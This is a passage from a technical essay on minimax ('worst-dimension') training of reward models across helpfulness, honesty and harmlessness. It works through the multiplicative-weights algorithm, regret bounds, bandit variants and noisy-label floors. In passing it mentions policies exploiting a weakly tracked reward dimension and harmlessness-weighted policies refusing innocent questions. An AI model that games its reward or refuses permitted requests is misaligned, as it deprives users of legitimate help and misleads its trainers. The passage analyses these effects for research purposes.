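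The dimension with the lowest accuracy can also differ from the one with the highest loss. Suppose that a model orders 60% of honesty pairs correctly, always with a score gap of 0.4, and 75% of helpfulness pairs correctly, always with a gap of 4. Honesty has the lower accuracy, but its loss is 0.67, compared with 1.02 for helpfulness, because the model gives large gaps to the helpfulness pairs it orders wrongly. Worst-dimension training would therefore put its weight on helpfulness. Shrinking the helpfulness gaps to 1.1 would cut that loss to 0.56 without changing how the model ranks any pair.

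Training on accuracy isn't practical because accuracy changes in jumps and gives no gradient. When Diana and colleagues trained classifiers, they used the logarithmic loss to adjust the group weights but reported the share of wrong predictions. Their guarantee covers only the loss. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, both measures gave a similar trade-off between the worst group and the whole population, but this isn't guaranteed elsewhere. A developer who cares about ranking should check whether a dimension with a high loss also has low accuracy before giving it more weight.

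### Arguments for the rule

The most practical argument is that a policy can exploit a dimension that the score barely tracks. Average training can leave a dimension poorly tracked because improvements on other dimensions offset it. Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of this for a policy that serves users with different priorities. If a change helps the priorities with more than half of the total weight and hurts the rest by the same amount, the average improves, however badly the policy already served the rest. The same arithmetic applies to dimensions. With 73% of the weight on helpfulness and 27% on harmlessness, as in the pooled HH-RLHF data, a change that removes one unit of helpfulness loss lowers the average loss even if it adds as much as 2.7 units of harmlessness loss.

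This is a good reason to worry about a neglected dimension, but it doesn't show that minimising the worst loss fixes the problem. In the refusal example, the indifferent model no longer rewards the policy for answering, but its scores still don't distinguish dangerous borderline requests from safe ones. Minimising the worst loss can also address only the weaknesses that the comparisons measure. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions because the reward model rewarded those refusals, while a separate reward model penalised them. Comparisons from attempts to provoke bad behaviour contain few innocent questions, so a reward model could easily have this fault despite a low harmlessness loss.

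In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found some experimental support for focusing on the weaker of two objectives. They sampled eight replies at each turn of emotional-support conversations and had an AI judge score each reply from 0 to 1 for practical help and for emotional support. They took the lower of each reply's two scores, then used DPO to train a model towards the reply where it was highest and away from the reply where it was lowest. On unseen conversations, the average of the lower scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and both kinds of score improved. In price negotiations, where the starting model was already more balanced, the average rose only from 0.58 to 0.66.

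However, Tu and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting models and not with models trained on replies chosen by the sum of the scores. Training on the sum might have raised both scores too. The same judge supplied both the training and test scores. Taking the minimum for each reply also differs from worst-dimension training, which compares losses averaged over many pairs. A reward model can have equal average losses across dimensions and still give high scores to individual replies that are warm but useless.

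Another argument is that developers don't need to choose weights. Fixed weights are hard to justify, and people who disagree about them can still agree on a model that limits the loss under all of them. But the developer still has to choose the list of dimensions, and splitting one of them can change the model. The solution also gives each dimension a weight, which reflects how hard the dimension is to fit and not how much it matters. In the lopsided refusal example, harmlessness gets 98% of the weight because its labels are close to a coin toss. Limiting the loss under every possible set of weights also means guarding against sets that nobody would defend, such as one that counts only coherence. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.

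### Arguments against it

The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off is about people, and comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He held that people who didn't know what position they would have in society would choose institutions that are best for its least advantaged members. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that this gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, however little that person gains and however much everyone else loses. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would let one, who is otherwise healthy, recover fully, and would give the other, who has terminal cancer, a few more months to live. Under Rawls's principle, the cancer patient gets the drug, while Harsanyi would give it to the patient who benefits more.

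Rawls argues in his defence that taking from one person because others would gain more treats that person merely as a means. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that the two disagree because they hold different moral ideals, and that Rawls's approach expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. None of these ideals applies to a dimension of a reward model, so the moral defence against Harsanyi's examples doesn't work here. Diana and colleagues argue that a developer may want to limit the worst error in any setting with distinct contexts, and they apply their method to internet traffic, where fairness isn't at stake.

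Harsanyi also criticises the rule as a guide to decisions under uncertainty. Someone who always avoids the worst outcome would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. This objection depends on the bad outcome being unlikely, so it loses some force for reward models, because policy training searches for high scores and can make rare errors common. But the policy will exploit a weak dimension only if answers that are bad on that dimension also get high scores, so it is still pessimistic to assume that the worst dimension is certain to decide the outcome.

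A more technical objection is that losses on different dimensions may not be comparable. In the refusal example, a model that matched every label rate would still have a higher loss on harmlessness (0.611) than on helpfulness (0.500), because people disagree more about harmlessness. Martinez and colleagues note that such differences between groups can remain even when the input reveals the group, and they assume from the start that the labels are trustworthy. Average training has a comparability problem too, since adding up losses requires judging how much a unit of each is worth. But differences in the lowest possible loss don't affect which model it favours, because subtracting a constant from one dimension's loss lowers the average equally for every model. The same subtraction can change which dimension is worst, so some versions of worst-dimension training subtract a noise floor first.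 Even then, equal losses needn't be equally serious, since ranking a dull answer above a lively one can add as much loss as ranking dangerous instructions above a safe reply.

The cost to the other dimensions is the remaining objection, and its size varies. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. These were the accuracies, in per cent:

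| | Average over patients | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 19.0 |
| Equal weight for each group | 79.4 | 66.8 |
| Minimax training | 76.2 | 72.6 |

The ordinary model was wrong about four-fifths of the patients in its worst group, which few people would defend. But equal fixed weights achieved most of the improvement. Switching from equal weights to minimax training raised the worst group's score by another 5.8 points and lowered the average by 3.2.

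The exchange can be much less favourable. In the example with label rates of 1% and 51%, moving p from 0.45 to 0.5 lowers the harmlessness loss by 0.007 and raises the helpfulness loss by 0.093. Worst-dimension training makes such exchanges however small the gain, as long as no other dimension's loss rises above the worst one. The ratio of the final dimension weights gives the rate of exchange. With harmlessness at 98% and helpfulness at 2%, the last small reduction in harmlessness loss raises helpfulness loss by 49 times as much, while at 60% and 40% it raises it by 1.5 times as much. A developer can check these weights after training to decide whether the exchange was worthwhile.

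## The multiplicative-weights algorithm and why it converges

The usual algorithm for worst-dimension training finds the right dimension weights by treating training as a repeated game. In each round, one player sets the dimension weights w and the other updates the model parameters θ. The model player tries to minimize the weighted loss f(θ, w) = Σ_i w_i L_i(θ) and the weight player tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum. The weight player is a formula that keeps k numbers in memory, and the model player is the ordinary training code.

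When neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone, the model is minimax, meaning no other model has a lower worst-dimension loss. All the weight is then on the dimensions with the highest loss, so the model's weighted loss equals its worst loss. Any other model has at least as high a weighted loss under the same weights, and its worst loss is at least as high as its weighted loss.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed that a simple rule for repeated play leads towards such a solution. Their analysis also gives a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem: in a zero-sum game with randomised strategies, it makes no difference which player reveals its strategy first.

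### The algorithm line by line

1. Set every dimension weight to 1/k.
2. Train the model to minimise Σ_i w_i L_i(θ).
3. Measure the model's loss L_i(θ) on each dimension.
4. Multiply each weight w_i by exp(η L_i(θ)), where η is the step size.
5. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
6. Go back to line 2. After T rounds, output the average of the T models, or one of them drawn at random.

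A faster version takes one gradient step in line 2 instead of training to the minimum. Sagawa and colleagues use this version for group DRO and report that it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, because computing the loss and its gradient takes nearly all the time in both.

Suppose that three dimensions start with equal weights, the model's losses are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65, and the step size is 1. One update gives:

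| | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.333 | 1.568 | 0.306 |
| Honesty | 0.50 | 0.333 | 1.649 | 0.321 |
| Harmlessness | 0.65 | 0.333 | 1.916 | 0.373 |

Only the differences between losses matter, because adding the same amount to every loss multiplies every weight by the same factor, which line 5 removes. In one update, the ratio of the harmlessness weight to the helpfulness weight grows by a factor of exp(0.20), or about 1.22. If the losses never changed, ten updates would bring the weights to 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. In real training, the extra weight lowers the harmlessness loss, which slows the shift.

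Researchers have rediscovered this rule many times. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) describe versions of it from machine learning, optimisation and game theory. Their decision maker tries to minimise losses, so the rule shrinks the weights on options with high losses. Here the weight player gains from high losses, so the sign in the exponent is positive. They also describe the rule as a softer form of fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s in which each player plays the best response to the opponent's past moves.

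The update should be gradual because moving all the weight to the worst dimension at each step can prevent convergence. In the earlier refusal example, where a single probability p has to fit both sets of labels, putting all the weight on helpfulness sets p to 0.2 and makes harmlessness the worst dimension. Moving all the weight to harmlessness then sets p to 0.7 and makes helpfulness the worst. The model keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.7 and never reaches the minimax value of 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in an earlier group DRO algorithm that picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, and they call the gradual update their main improvement on it.

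### Bounding the weight player's regret

The weight player's regret is the gap between what it would have received by keeping all the weight on the best single dimension in hindsight and what it did receive. The proof follows the total of the weights before rescaling,

Φ_t = Σ_i exp(η Σ_{s≤t} L_i(θ_s)),

which starts at Φ_0 = k. After T rounds this total is at least as large as its largest term, so

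ln Φ_T ≥ η max_i Σ_t L_i(θ_t).

To bound the total from above, consider how much it grows in one round. Since w_t is the rescaled version of the terms in Φ_{t−1},

Φ_t / Φ_{t−1} = Σ_i w_{t,i} exp(η L_i(θ_t)) ≤ exp(η f(θ_t, w_t) + η²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about the average of an exponential when the quantity in the exponent varies within a range of known width. It requires the losses to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the growth over all rounds gives

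ln Φ_T ≤ ln k + η Σ_t f(θ_t, w_t) + Tη²/8.

Combining the two bounds and dividing by ηT gives the average regret:

max_i (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t) − (1/T) Σ_t f(θ_t, w_t) ≤ ln k / (ηT) + η/8.

The first term is the price of starting without knowing which dimension will be hardest, and it shrinks when the weights move faster. The second is the price of overreacting to each round's losses, and it grows when they move faster. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln k / T), where both terms are equal and the average regret is at most

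√(ln k / 2T).

For k = 4 and T = 10,000, the step size is 0.033 and the bound is 0.008. The bound grows slowly with the number of dimensions and would be only 0.015 for k = 100.

This argument holds regardless of whether the models come from a convex problem, a deep network, an opponent who knows the current weights or any other source. Arora and colleagues attribute the method's wide use to this lack of assumptions.

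The published constants differ. The original bound by Freund and Schapire is √(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T, or 0.017 in this example. Diana and colleagues use the tighter √(ln k / 2T), but they print the step size as 8 ln k / T, without the square root. That step size keeps the first term of the regret bound at 1/8 however long training runs, so anyone who implements the method from the proof has to restore the square root. Their algorithm also starts each weight at the group's share of the data. With those starting weights, ln k in the proof has to be replaced by the logarithm of one over the smallest share, so a very rare dimension makes the guarantee somewhat weaker.

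### From regret to the minimax value

The model player has regret too: the average weighted loss it paid, minus the average that the best single model would have paid against the same sequence of weights. Let R_w and R_θ be the two average regrets, w̄ the average of the weights over all rounds, and V the lowest worst-dimension loss that any model can reach. Adding the definitions of the two regrets cancels the loss that the players exchanged and leaves

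max_i (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t) = min_θ f(θ, w̄) + R_w + R_θ ≤ V + R_w + R_θ.

The last step holds because the minimax model's weighted loss can't exceed V under any weights. The left side is the worst dimension's loss, averaged over the models from all T rounds. It exceeds the best achievable value by at most the sum of the two average regrets, so the algorithm converges whenever both go to zero.

The model player's regret is usually the larger part. Suppose a developer freezes the language model inside a reward model and trains only the last layer. The score is then a linear function of fixed features, and the logarithmic loss is convex in that layer's parameters. For gradient descent on convex losses, the average regret after T rounds is at most GD/√T, where G is the maximum length of the gradient and D is the greatest distance between two allowed parameter settings. If the features of two answers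 differ by a vector of length at most 1, and the developer keeps the parameter vector within length 5, then G = 1 and D = 10. After 10,000 rounds, the model player's average regret is therefore at most 0.1.

The weight player's regret bound of 0.008 also needs adjusting, because it holds only for losses between 0 and 1, and the logarithmic loss can exceed 1. A pair ordered wrongly by a gap of 5 has a loss of about 5. Arora and colleagues divide all losses by their largest possible value before updating the weights, which increases the regret bound by the same factor, here to 0.04. The guaranteed gap is therefore about 0.14 in total. This is useful but loose, since average training in the refusal example had a worst loss only 0.21 above the minimax value. Making the guarantee ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many rounds.

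### The average model and the last model

In the convex case, averaging the parameters over all rounds gives a single model whose loss on each dimension is at most the average of the individual models' losses on that dimension. Its worst loss is therefore within R_w + R_θ of V. Drawing a model at random from the T rounds doesn't require convexity, but the guarantee then covers only the expected loss on each dimension. Suppose half the models have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on two dimensions, and the other half have 0.8 and 0.2. The expected loss is 0.5 on both dimensions, but every model has a worst loss of 0.8.

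The theorem's guarantee does not cover the model from the last round, which a developer would normally keep. The refusal example shows this problem and how much depends on the step size η. If refusing scores d higher than answering, the harmlessness loss is d/2 lower than the helpfulness loss, so each update subtracts ηd/2 from the log-odds of the harmlessness weight. The minimax solution has d = 0 and a harmlessness weight of 0.6.

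Suppose training starts from equal weights and fits the model fully in every round. With a step size of 1, ten updates raise the harmlessness weight from 0.50 to 0.59, and p is within half a percentage point of 0.5. With a step size of 10, the harmlessness weight settles into a cycle between 0.29 and 0.91. The model alternates between p = 0.345 and p = 0.655, with worst losses of 0.87 and 0.94, compared with 0.69 for the minimax model, so the last model is worse than the minimax model whichever round training stops in. But the score gaps in the two halves of the cycle are −0.64 and +0.64, which average to zero, so the averaged model is exactly minimax.

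If the step size is too small, the weights barely move and the algorithm reduces to average training with equal weights. This happens when ηT is far below 1, because with losses between 0 and 1, the ratio of two weights can change by at most a factor of exp(ηT) over the whole run. In the refusal example, 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.001 bring the harmlessness weight only to 0.52.

The weights can also overshoot at smaller step sizes if the model moves slowly, because weight keeps building up on a dimension before the model responds. If the model in the refusal example changes d by one gradient step of size α per round instead of training fully, the weights start to overshoot once η exceeds roughly α/4, although the swings die out as long as both steps are small. A developer therefore has to tune the two step sizes together. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for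 group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, got their best results with a model step that shrank as 1/√t over the rounds t and a fixed weight step proportional to 1/√T, with both constants set by automated search. This fixed step requires choosing the number of rounds, T, in advance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, give versions with changing step sizes that a developer can stop at any time, though their guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

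### What carries over to a deep network

When training changes the whole network, the losses are no longer convex in the parameters. The weight player's regret bound still holds because it doesn't depend on convexity. But gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to have low regret, and averaging the parameters of several networks can produce a network that is worse than all of them.

Diana and colleagues avoid the first problem by assuming an oracle, a procedure that finds the best model for any given weights. The model player then has no regret. After ln k / (2ε²) rounds, a model drawn at random has an expected loss on each dimension that is at most ε above the best achievable worst-dimension value. With four dimensions and ε = 0.01, that means 6,931 complete training runs, which is feasible for a linear score on frozen features but not for a large reward model. A real training run also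 doesn't find the exact minimum. If every run ends within δ of the lowest possible weighted loss, the model player's average regret is at most δ, so the guarantee worsens by at most δ. Nobody knows δ for a deep network. In their classification experiments, Diana and colleagues use heuristics in place of the oracle and study the resulting gap between theory and practice empirically.

Even with a perfect oracle, the algorithm can fail to produce a good single model. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with two data points in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6. For any fixed weights, however, the model with the lowest weighted loss is one of two others, both with a worst loss of 1.0. An algorithm that trains to the minimum in every round therefore finds only those two. Choosing between them at random satisfies the theorem, because each is very good on the point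 where the other is bad, but it never yields the minimax model.

Reward models can get around this, unlike classifiers judged by their error rate, because the loss on a comparison is a convex function of the score gap, whatever network computed the scores. If a developer saves the model from every round and scores each answer with the mean of their scores, the combined model's loss on each dimension is at most the saved models' average loss on that dimension. The guarantee therefore holds for the combined model without any assumption about the parameters, provided the model player's regret was low. Scoring an answer with thousands of networks would take too much compute, but a modest random sample of the saved models approximates the mean.

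In practice, most developers keep a single model. GR-DPO, like the group DRO algorithm it builds on, takes gradient steps instead of training to the minimum in each round. Sagawa and colleagues prove convergence only for convex losses and use experiments to support applying the algorithm to image and text networks. In one set of comparisons, they kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which helps protect against stopping at a bad point in a cycle.

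A developer can also estimate how much room for improvement is left. For any weights, the lowest achievable weighted loss is a lower bound on the minimax value V. After the run, the developer can fix the weights at their average w̄, train one more model, and compare its weighted loss with the worst loss of the model they plan to keep. If the two are close, other weights are unlikely to help. In the refusal example, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a bound of 0.693, which equals V. With a deep network, the comparison is only evidence, because training may stop above the true minimum and so overestimate the bound.

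### Reweighting the loss or resampling the data

Training on a large dataset uses small batches, so the developer must choose how to apply the dimension weights to each batch. Reweighting draws comparisons at their natural rates and multiplies each one's loss by its dimension's weight divided by that dimension's share of the data. Resampling draws comparisons from each dimension in proportion to its weight and leaves the losses unchanged. Both give the same gradient on average, but with different amounts of noise.

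Suppose harmlessness supplies 5% of the comparisons and the algorithm gives it 60% of the weight. In a batch of 64, reweighting multiplies each of about three harmlessness comparisons by 12 and each of the other 61 by 0.42. If individual gradients are about equally noisy, this batch is as informative as nine equally weighted comparisons. Resampling puts about 38 harmlessness comparisons in the batch and makes full use of all 64. But it goes through the small harmlessness set many times for each pass over the rest, and it rarely samples dimensions with little weight. If a dimension has a weight of 2%, a batch of 64 holds about one comparison from it, far too few to tell whether that dimension has started to get worse.

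The choice matters less when all dimensions share the same pairs of answers, as in UltraFeedback. The network computes one score gap per pair, and the loss for every dimension with a label for that pair can be calculated from the gap with almost no extra computation. Reweighting then combines several losses on the same pair, and every batch provides a loss estimate for most dimensions.

### Learning the weights from one dimension at a time

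Resampling can go as far as drawing a single comparison per round, so that the algorithm sees the loss on only one dimension. Learning from such partial information is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine they played. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied it without any statistical assumptions about the machines. Soma and colleagues adapted the EXP3 algorithm from this literature to group DRO. In each round it

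1. draws a dimension i with probability w_i,
2. draws one comparison from that dimension and takes a gradient step on its loss ℓ,
3. multiplies w_i by exp(η ℓ / w_i) and rescales all the weights.

Dividing by w_i, which statisticians call importance weighting, corrects for how rarely the algorithm samples a dimension. The algorithm samples dimension i with probability w_i and then records ℓ / w_i, so on average it records ℓ. Without the division, a dimension with little weight would receive few updates and could stay neglected even if its loss were high.

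Dividing each observed loss by its dimension's weight makes the estimates noisy. A loss of 0.7 counts as 1.4 on a dimension with half the weight, but as 35 on one with 2% of it. For four dimensions, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, Soma and colleagues derive a step size of 0.008. With that step size, the first observation raises its dimension's weight by 1% before rescaling, and the second by 34%. The regret bound is also larger, because k ln k replaces ln k under the square root. The weight player's average regret is at most √(2k ln k / T), which is 0.033 here, four times the bound for an algorithm that sees every loss.

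Sagawa and colleagues also use one comparison per round, but they draw the group uniformly and scale the gradient by its weight. Their convergence proof applies a general method for noisy minimax problems from *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* by Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009). The resulting bound has a factor of k outside the square root, so in the example with the linear reward model and 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed gap is about 2.0 with uniform sampling, compared with 0.27 with EXP3 and 0.14 when every round uses the exact losses. A model that gives all answers the same score has a loss of only 0.69, so the guarantee for uniform sampling is still uninformative after 10,000 rounds.

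Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in the proof for EXP3. The loss on each dimension depends on the current model, which depends on the algorithm's earlier random draws, and the proof doesn't handle this dependence properly. They repaired it with a variant called Exp3-IX, which adds a small constant to the denominator of the importance weight and converges at the same rate. They also showed that drawing one comparison from every dimension in each round restores the rate of √(ln k / T). This uses k times as many comparisons per round, so the total number of comparisons needed is about the same. Soma and colleagues proved that no method limited to one comparison per round can converge faster than order √(k / T).

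In their experiments, Soma and colleagues replaced plain EXP3 with EXP3P, a more stable version, because plain EXP3's results vary so much between runs that it often fails. On US census data with six groups defined by race and gender, their algorithms converged faster than the one that used uniform sampling. In artificial problems with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups. A reward model rarely has more than five or six dimensions, and a batch can usually include comparisons from all of them, so developers have little reason to accept the noise of the bandit version.

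### Frequent dimensions and smoothed losses

A batch that includes several dimensions creates another risk if the algorithm sums each dimension's losses instead of averaging them. Suppose a batch of 100 contains 73 helpfulness comparisons with a mean loss of 0.5 and 27 harmlessness comparisons with a mean loss of 0.8. The sums are 36.5 and 21.6, so an update based on them would move weight towards helpfulness, the easier dimension.

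Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, call this frequency bias and correct it. They train language models on mathematics problems grouped by difficulty, which they measure by how often the model has recently solved each problem. They compute each group's weight from its mean loss in the batch, smoothed with a moving average over past batches, rather than from its summed loss. In a small study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with the corrected version. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the corrected one kept about 24 active. The corrected version introduced the mean loss and the smoothing at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which of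 them helped.

The correction applies to the weights but not fully to the gradient. Panaganti and colleagues multiply each problem's contribution by its group's weight without dividing by the group's share of the batch. A group's total influence is its weight times its share, so common groups still count for more. They offer an option to divide by the share when updating the weights, but dividing a mean loss by the share favours rare groups even when all losses are equal. For value dimensions, it is cleaner to update the weights with mean losses and divide by the share only in the gradient.

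The moving average also changes what the algorithm optimises. Multiplicative weights accumulate losses over all rounds, so a small but lasting difference between two dimensions eventually shifts nearly all the weight. A moving average forgets old losses, so the weights settle at values proportional to exp(η L_i(θ)) for the current losses. Panaganti and colleagues show that training with such weights minimises

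(1/η) ln Σ_i exp(η L_i(θ)),

a smooth approximation that exceeds the worst loss by at most ln k / η. Here η sets how closely the objective follows the worst dimension, and more rounds of training don't close the gap. With four dimensions, η has to be about 139 to guarantee a gap of 0.01. In the refusal example with η = 1, the harmlessness weight stops at 0.52, while the accumulating rule with the same step size reaches 0.59 after ten rounds and goes on to 0.60. A developer who smooths the losses in this way therefore needs a much larger η than one who lets them accumulate, and a low setting gives something close to average training with equal weights.

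## Dimensions with noisy labels

Worst-dimension training treats a high loss as a sign that the model needs more training on that dimension. But the loss can also be high because people label similar pairs in opposite ways, and extra weight can't change that. If a share r of the labels favours one answer, the best prediction is r itself, which leaves a loss of

−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

This is the noise floor for that kind of pair. It is 0 when the labels are unanimous, 0.325 when they split 90–10, 0.611 at 70–30, and 0.693 (ln 2) when they split evenly. A dimension's noise floor is the average of its pairs' floors.

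### A dimension labelled by coin flips

Suppose annotators settle every honesty comparison by flipping a coin. No model can then get its honesty loss below 0.693, so its worst loss across dimensions must be at least 0.693 too.

If honesty has its own pairs and the model can distinguish them from the others, many models tie for the lowest worst-dimension loss. They only have to score both answers equally on each honesty pair and keep the loss on every other dimension at or below 0.693. A model with a helpfulness loss of 0.40 therefore ties with one whose helpfulness loss is 0.69, even though the second has learned almost nothing about helpfulness.

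The result is worse if all dimensions share the same pairs, as in UltraFeedback, because any gap between the two scores then raises the honesty loss, to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and to 1.13 for a gap of 2. The only minimax model therefore gives every answer the same score, however clear the helpfulness labels are.

The multiplicative-weights algorithm steadily shifts weight to the dimension from which the model can learn nothing. For example, suppose four dimensions have separate pairs, with a loss of 0.45 on three of them and 0.693 on honesty. With the step size of 0.033 from the earlier regret calculation, the honesty weight grows about 3,000 times as much as each of the others over 1,000 rounds and makes up 99.9% of the total. By then the honesty gradient averages zero, so nearly all of each training step is random.

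He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, produced this failure deliberately. They trained networks on images that each contained two handwritten digits, with one task per digit, and randomised some of the training labels for one digit. When they randomised 80% of that digit's training labels, group DRO quickly moved substantial weight to the noisy task, and accuracy on the clean task suffered. At extreme noise levels, the clean task's weight could fall to zero.

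### Subtracting the floor

The main fix is to compare the loss on each dimension with the loss a good model could achieve. Training minimises the largest excess loss, L_i(θ) − L_i*, where L_i* is a reference model's loss on dimension i. Minimising the largest raw loss is the special case in which L_i* is the same for every dimension.

In the refusal example, helpfulness labels favour refusing 20% of the time and harmlessness labels 70%, so the loss floors are 0.500 and 0.611. The raw losses differ by half the score gap d between refusing and answering. The excess losses are therefore equal when d/2 = 0.500 − 0.611, which gives d = −0.22 and p = 0.445. The table also shows the lopsided version, with label rates of 1% and 51%.

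| Label rates | Rule | p | Helpfulness excess | Harmlessness excess | Harmlessness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 70% | Worst loss | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.082 | 60% |
| 20% and 70% | Worst excess | 0.445 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 49% |
| 1% and 51% | Worst loss | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.000 | 98% |
| 1% and 51% | Worst excess | 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 42% |

The change is small in the original example and large in the lopsided one. Under the excess rule, the model mostly follows the clearer labels, whereas the raw rule does not account for how strong the labels are.

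Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study the same idea under the name of minimax regret. Unlike the regret in the convergence proof, this one compares a model with the best available model for each test distribution. In their example, one source of data always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single estimate has to serve for both means, and the only candidates are 0.3 and 0.6. These are the squared losses:

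| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the noisy source | Worst loss | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The raw rule selects 0.6, although it is far from 0.1 and only slightly better than 0.3 on the noisy source. The excess rule selects 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which the raw rule does better. Model A has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, model B has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and model C has losses of 0 and 1. Model C sets the first distribution's floor at 0, so the excess rule selects A over B for a slightly lower loss on the first distribution, despite A's much higher loss on the second. In reward modelling, a specialist can likewise set a target that no balanced model could meet, as with the small harmlessness specialists that favoured refusal almost everywhere on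 XSTest.

Excess loss doesn't fully remove the influence of a dimension whose labels are split 50–50 either. Suppose that helpfulness labels favour one answer 90% of the time, while honesty labels for the same pairs favour each answer half the time. The excess rule sets p, the predicted probability that the more helpful answer is preferred, to 0.715 instead of 0.9 and gives honesty 46% of the weight, because any confident score predicts a 50–50 split poorly. This is defensible if people are evenly divided about honesty. If the annotators were guessing, the developer should leave the dimension out until better labels exist.

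### Reference models and their failures

Nobody knows the true floors, so developers have to estimate them. The most direct way is to train one specialist per dimension and use its loss on held-out comparisons as the estimate. When each dimension has its own comparisons, the specialists together process about as much data as one mixed model, so total training compute roughly doubles. When four dimensions share the same pairs, training the specialists takes four extra runs.

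In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) use less compute to choose the mixture of text for pretraining a language model. They train a 280-million-parameter reference model on the default mixture, then train a second model of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's. They keep only the average domain weights from the second run and use them to sample data for an 8-billion-parameter model. The two small runs took 8% of the compute needed for the large one. On The Pile, a collection of 22 text domains, the new mixture improved the large model's predictions in every domain and raised its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 points. The gain was smaller when they used the second model's loss without subtracting the reference model's.

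The scheme was less reliable when the small models were scaled up. Xie and colleagues found that weights from a pair of 1-billion-parameter models helped the 8B model less than weights from the 280M pair. The 1B model trained with group DRO did worse in all 22 domains than one trained the ordinary way. The mixtures also differed, with the 280M run putting 61% of the weight on general web text and the 1B run favouring a different web collection.

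A more basic problem with using a single reference model trained on the default mixture is that, when dimensions conflict, its losses may already reflect neglect of one of them. In the refusal example, average training gave losses of 0.539 and 0.905. If these losses serve as the floors, the average-trained model has no excess on either dimension, and any change raises one of them above zero. The excess rule then reproduces average training exactly. The same happens whenever the reference model is Pareto-optimal among the models being considered. The DoReMi scheme can therefore correct inefficient training, but it counts loss caused by neglecting a dimension, whether deliberately or accidentally, as part of that dimension's natural difficulty, so a developer who wants to protect a neglected dimension needs a specialist for it.

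Specialists can also be wrong in both directions:

- **A weak reference model** sets the floor too high. If the harmlessness specialist in the refusal example learns nothing and stays at 0.693, the solution moves from p = 0.445 to 0.405, and the true excess on harmlessness rises from 0.133 to 0.178.
- **An overfitted reference model** sets the floor too low. If the specialist memorises labels and its loss on the training pairs is 0.30, the solution moves to p = 0.60 and harmlessness gets 80% of the weight. That is further towards the noisier dimension than the raw rule goes, and it is why the floor should come from held-out comparisons.

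Clipping can bring back some of the noise too. Xie and colleagues set negative excess loss to zero for each token because their optimiser needs non-negative losses. Suppose a pair's label is equally likely to go either way, and a reward model predicts 60% where the reference model predicts 50%. The excess is −0.18 for one label and +0.22 for the other, which averages 0.02. Clipping each comparison before averaging gives 0.11, more than five times the unclipped average. Averaging over the dimension before clipping avoids this.

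ExcessMTL, the method of He and colleagues, needs no reference model. It treats the loss as quadratic near its minimum, so it can estimate how far the loss is above that minimum from the gradient and the curvature. Calculating the curvature takes too much compute, so the method approximates it from past gradients. For each parameter, it divides the squared gradient by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, then adds the results across parameters. The multiplicative weights update then uses this estimate in place of the loss.

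He and colleagues tested the method with increasing amounts of label noise on the digit images, on photographs and drawings of objects, and on indoor scenes. In all three settings, the method kept performance on the clean tasks closest to the noise-free level. Equal fixed weights did almost as well on the digits, but not on the object images. When the labels for one of the four object tasks were completely random, every other adaptive method failed. Holding out 20% of the object data as a clean validation set for choosing the weights didn't solve the problem, because the model still trained on the noisy labels.

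There are two reasons to be cautious about using ExcessMTL on reward models. Each task in these experiments had its own output layer, while a reward model has to express every dimension in one score. The estimated excess also shrinks as past gradients accumulate in the denominator, even if the model makes no progress. If a gradient stayed the same size for 100 steps, the estimate would fall to a tenth of its starting value.

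### Label errors and real disagreement

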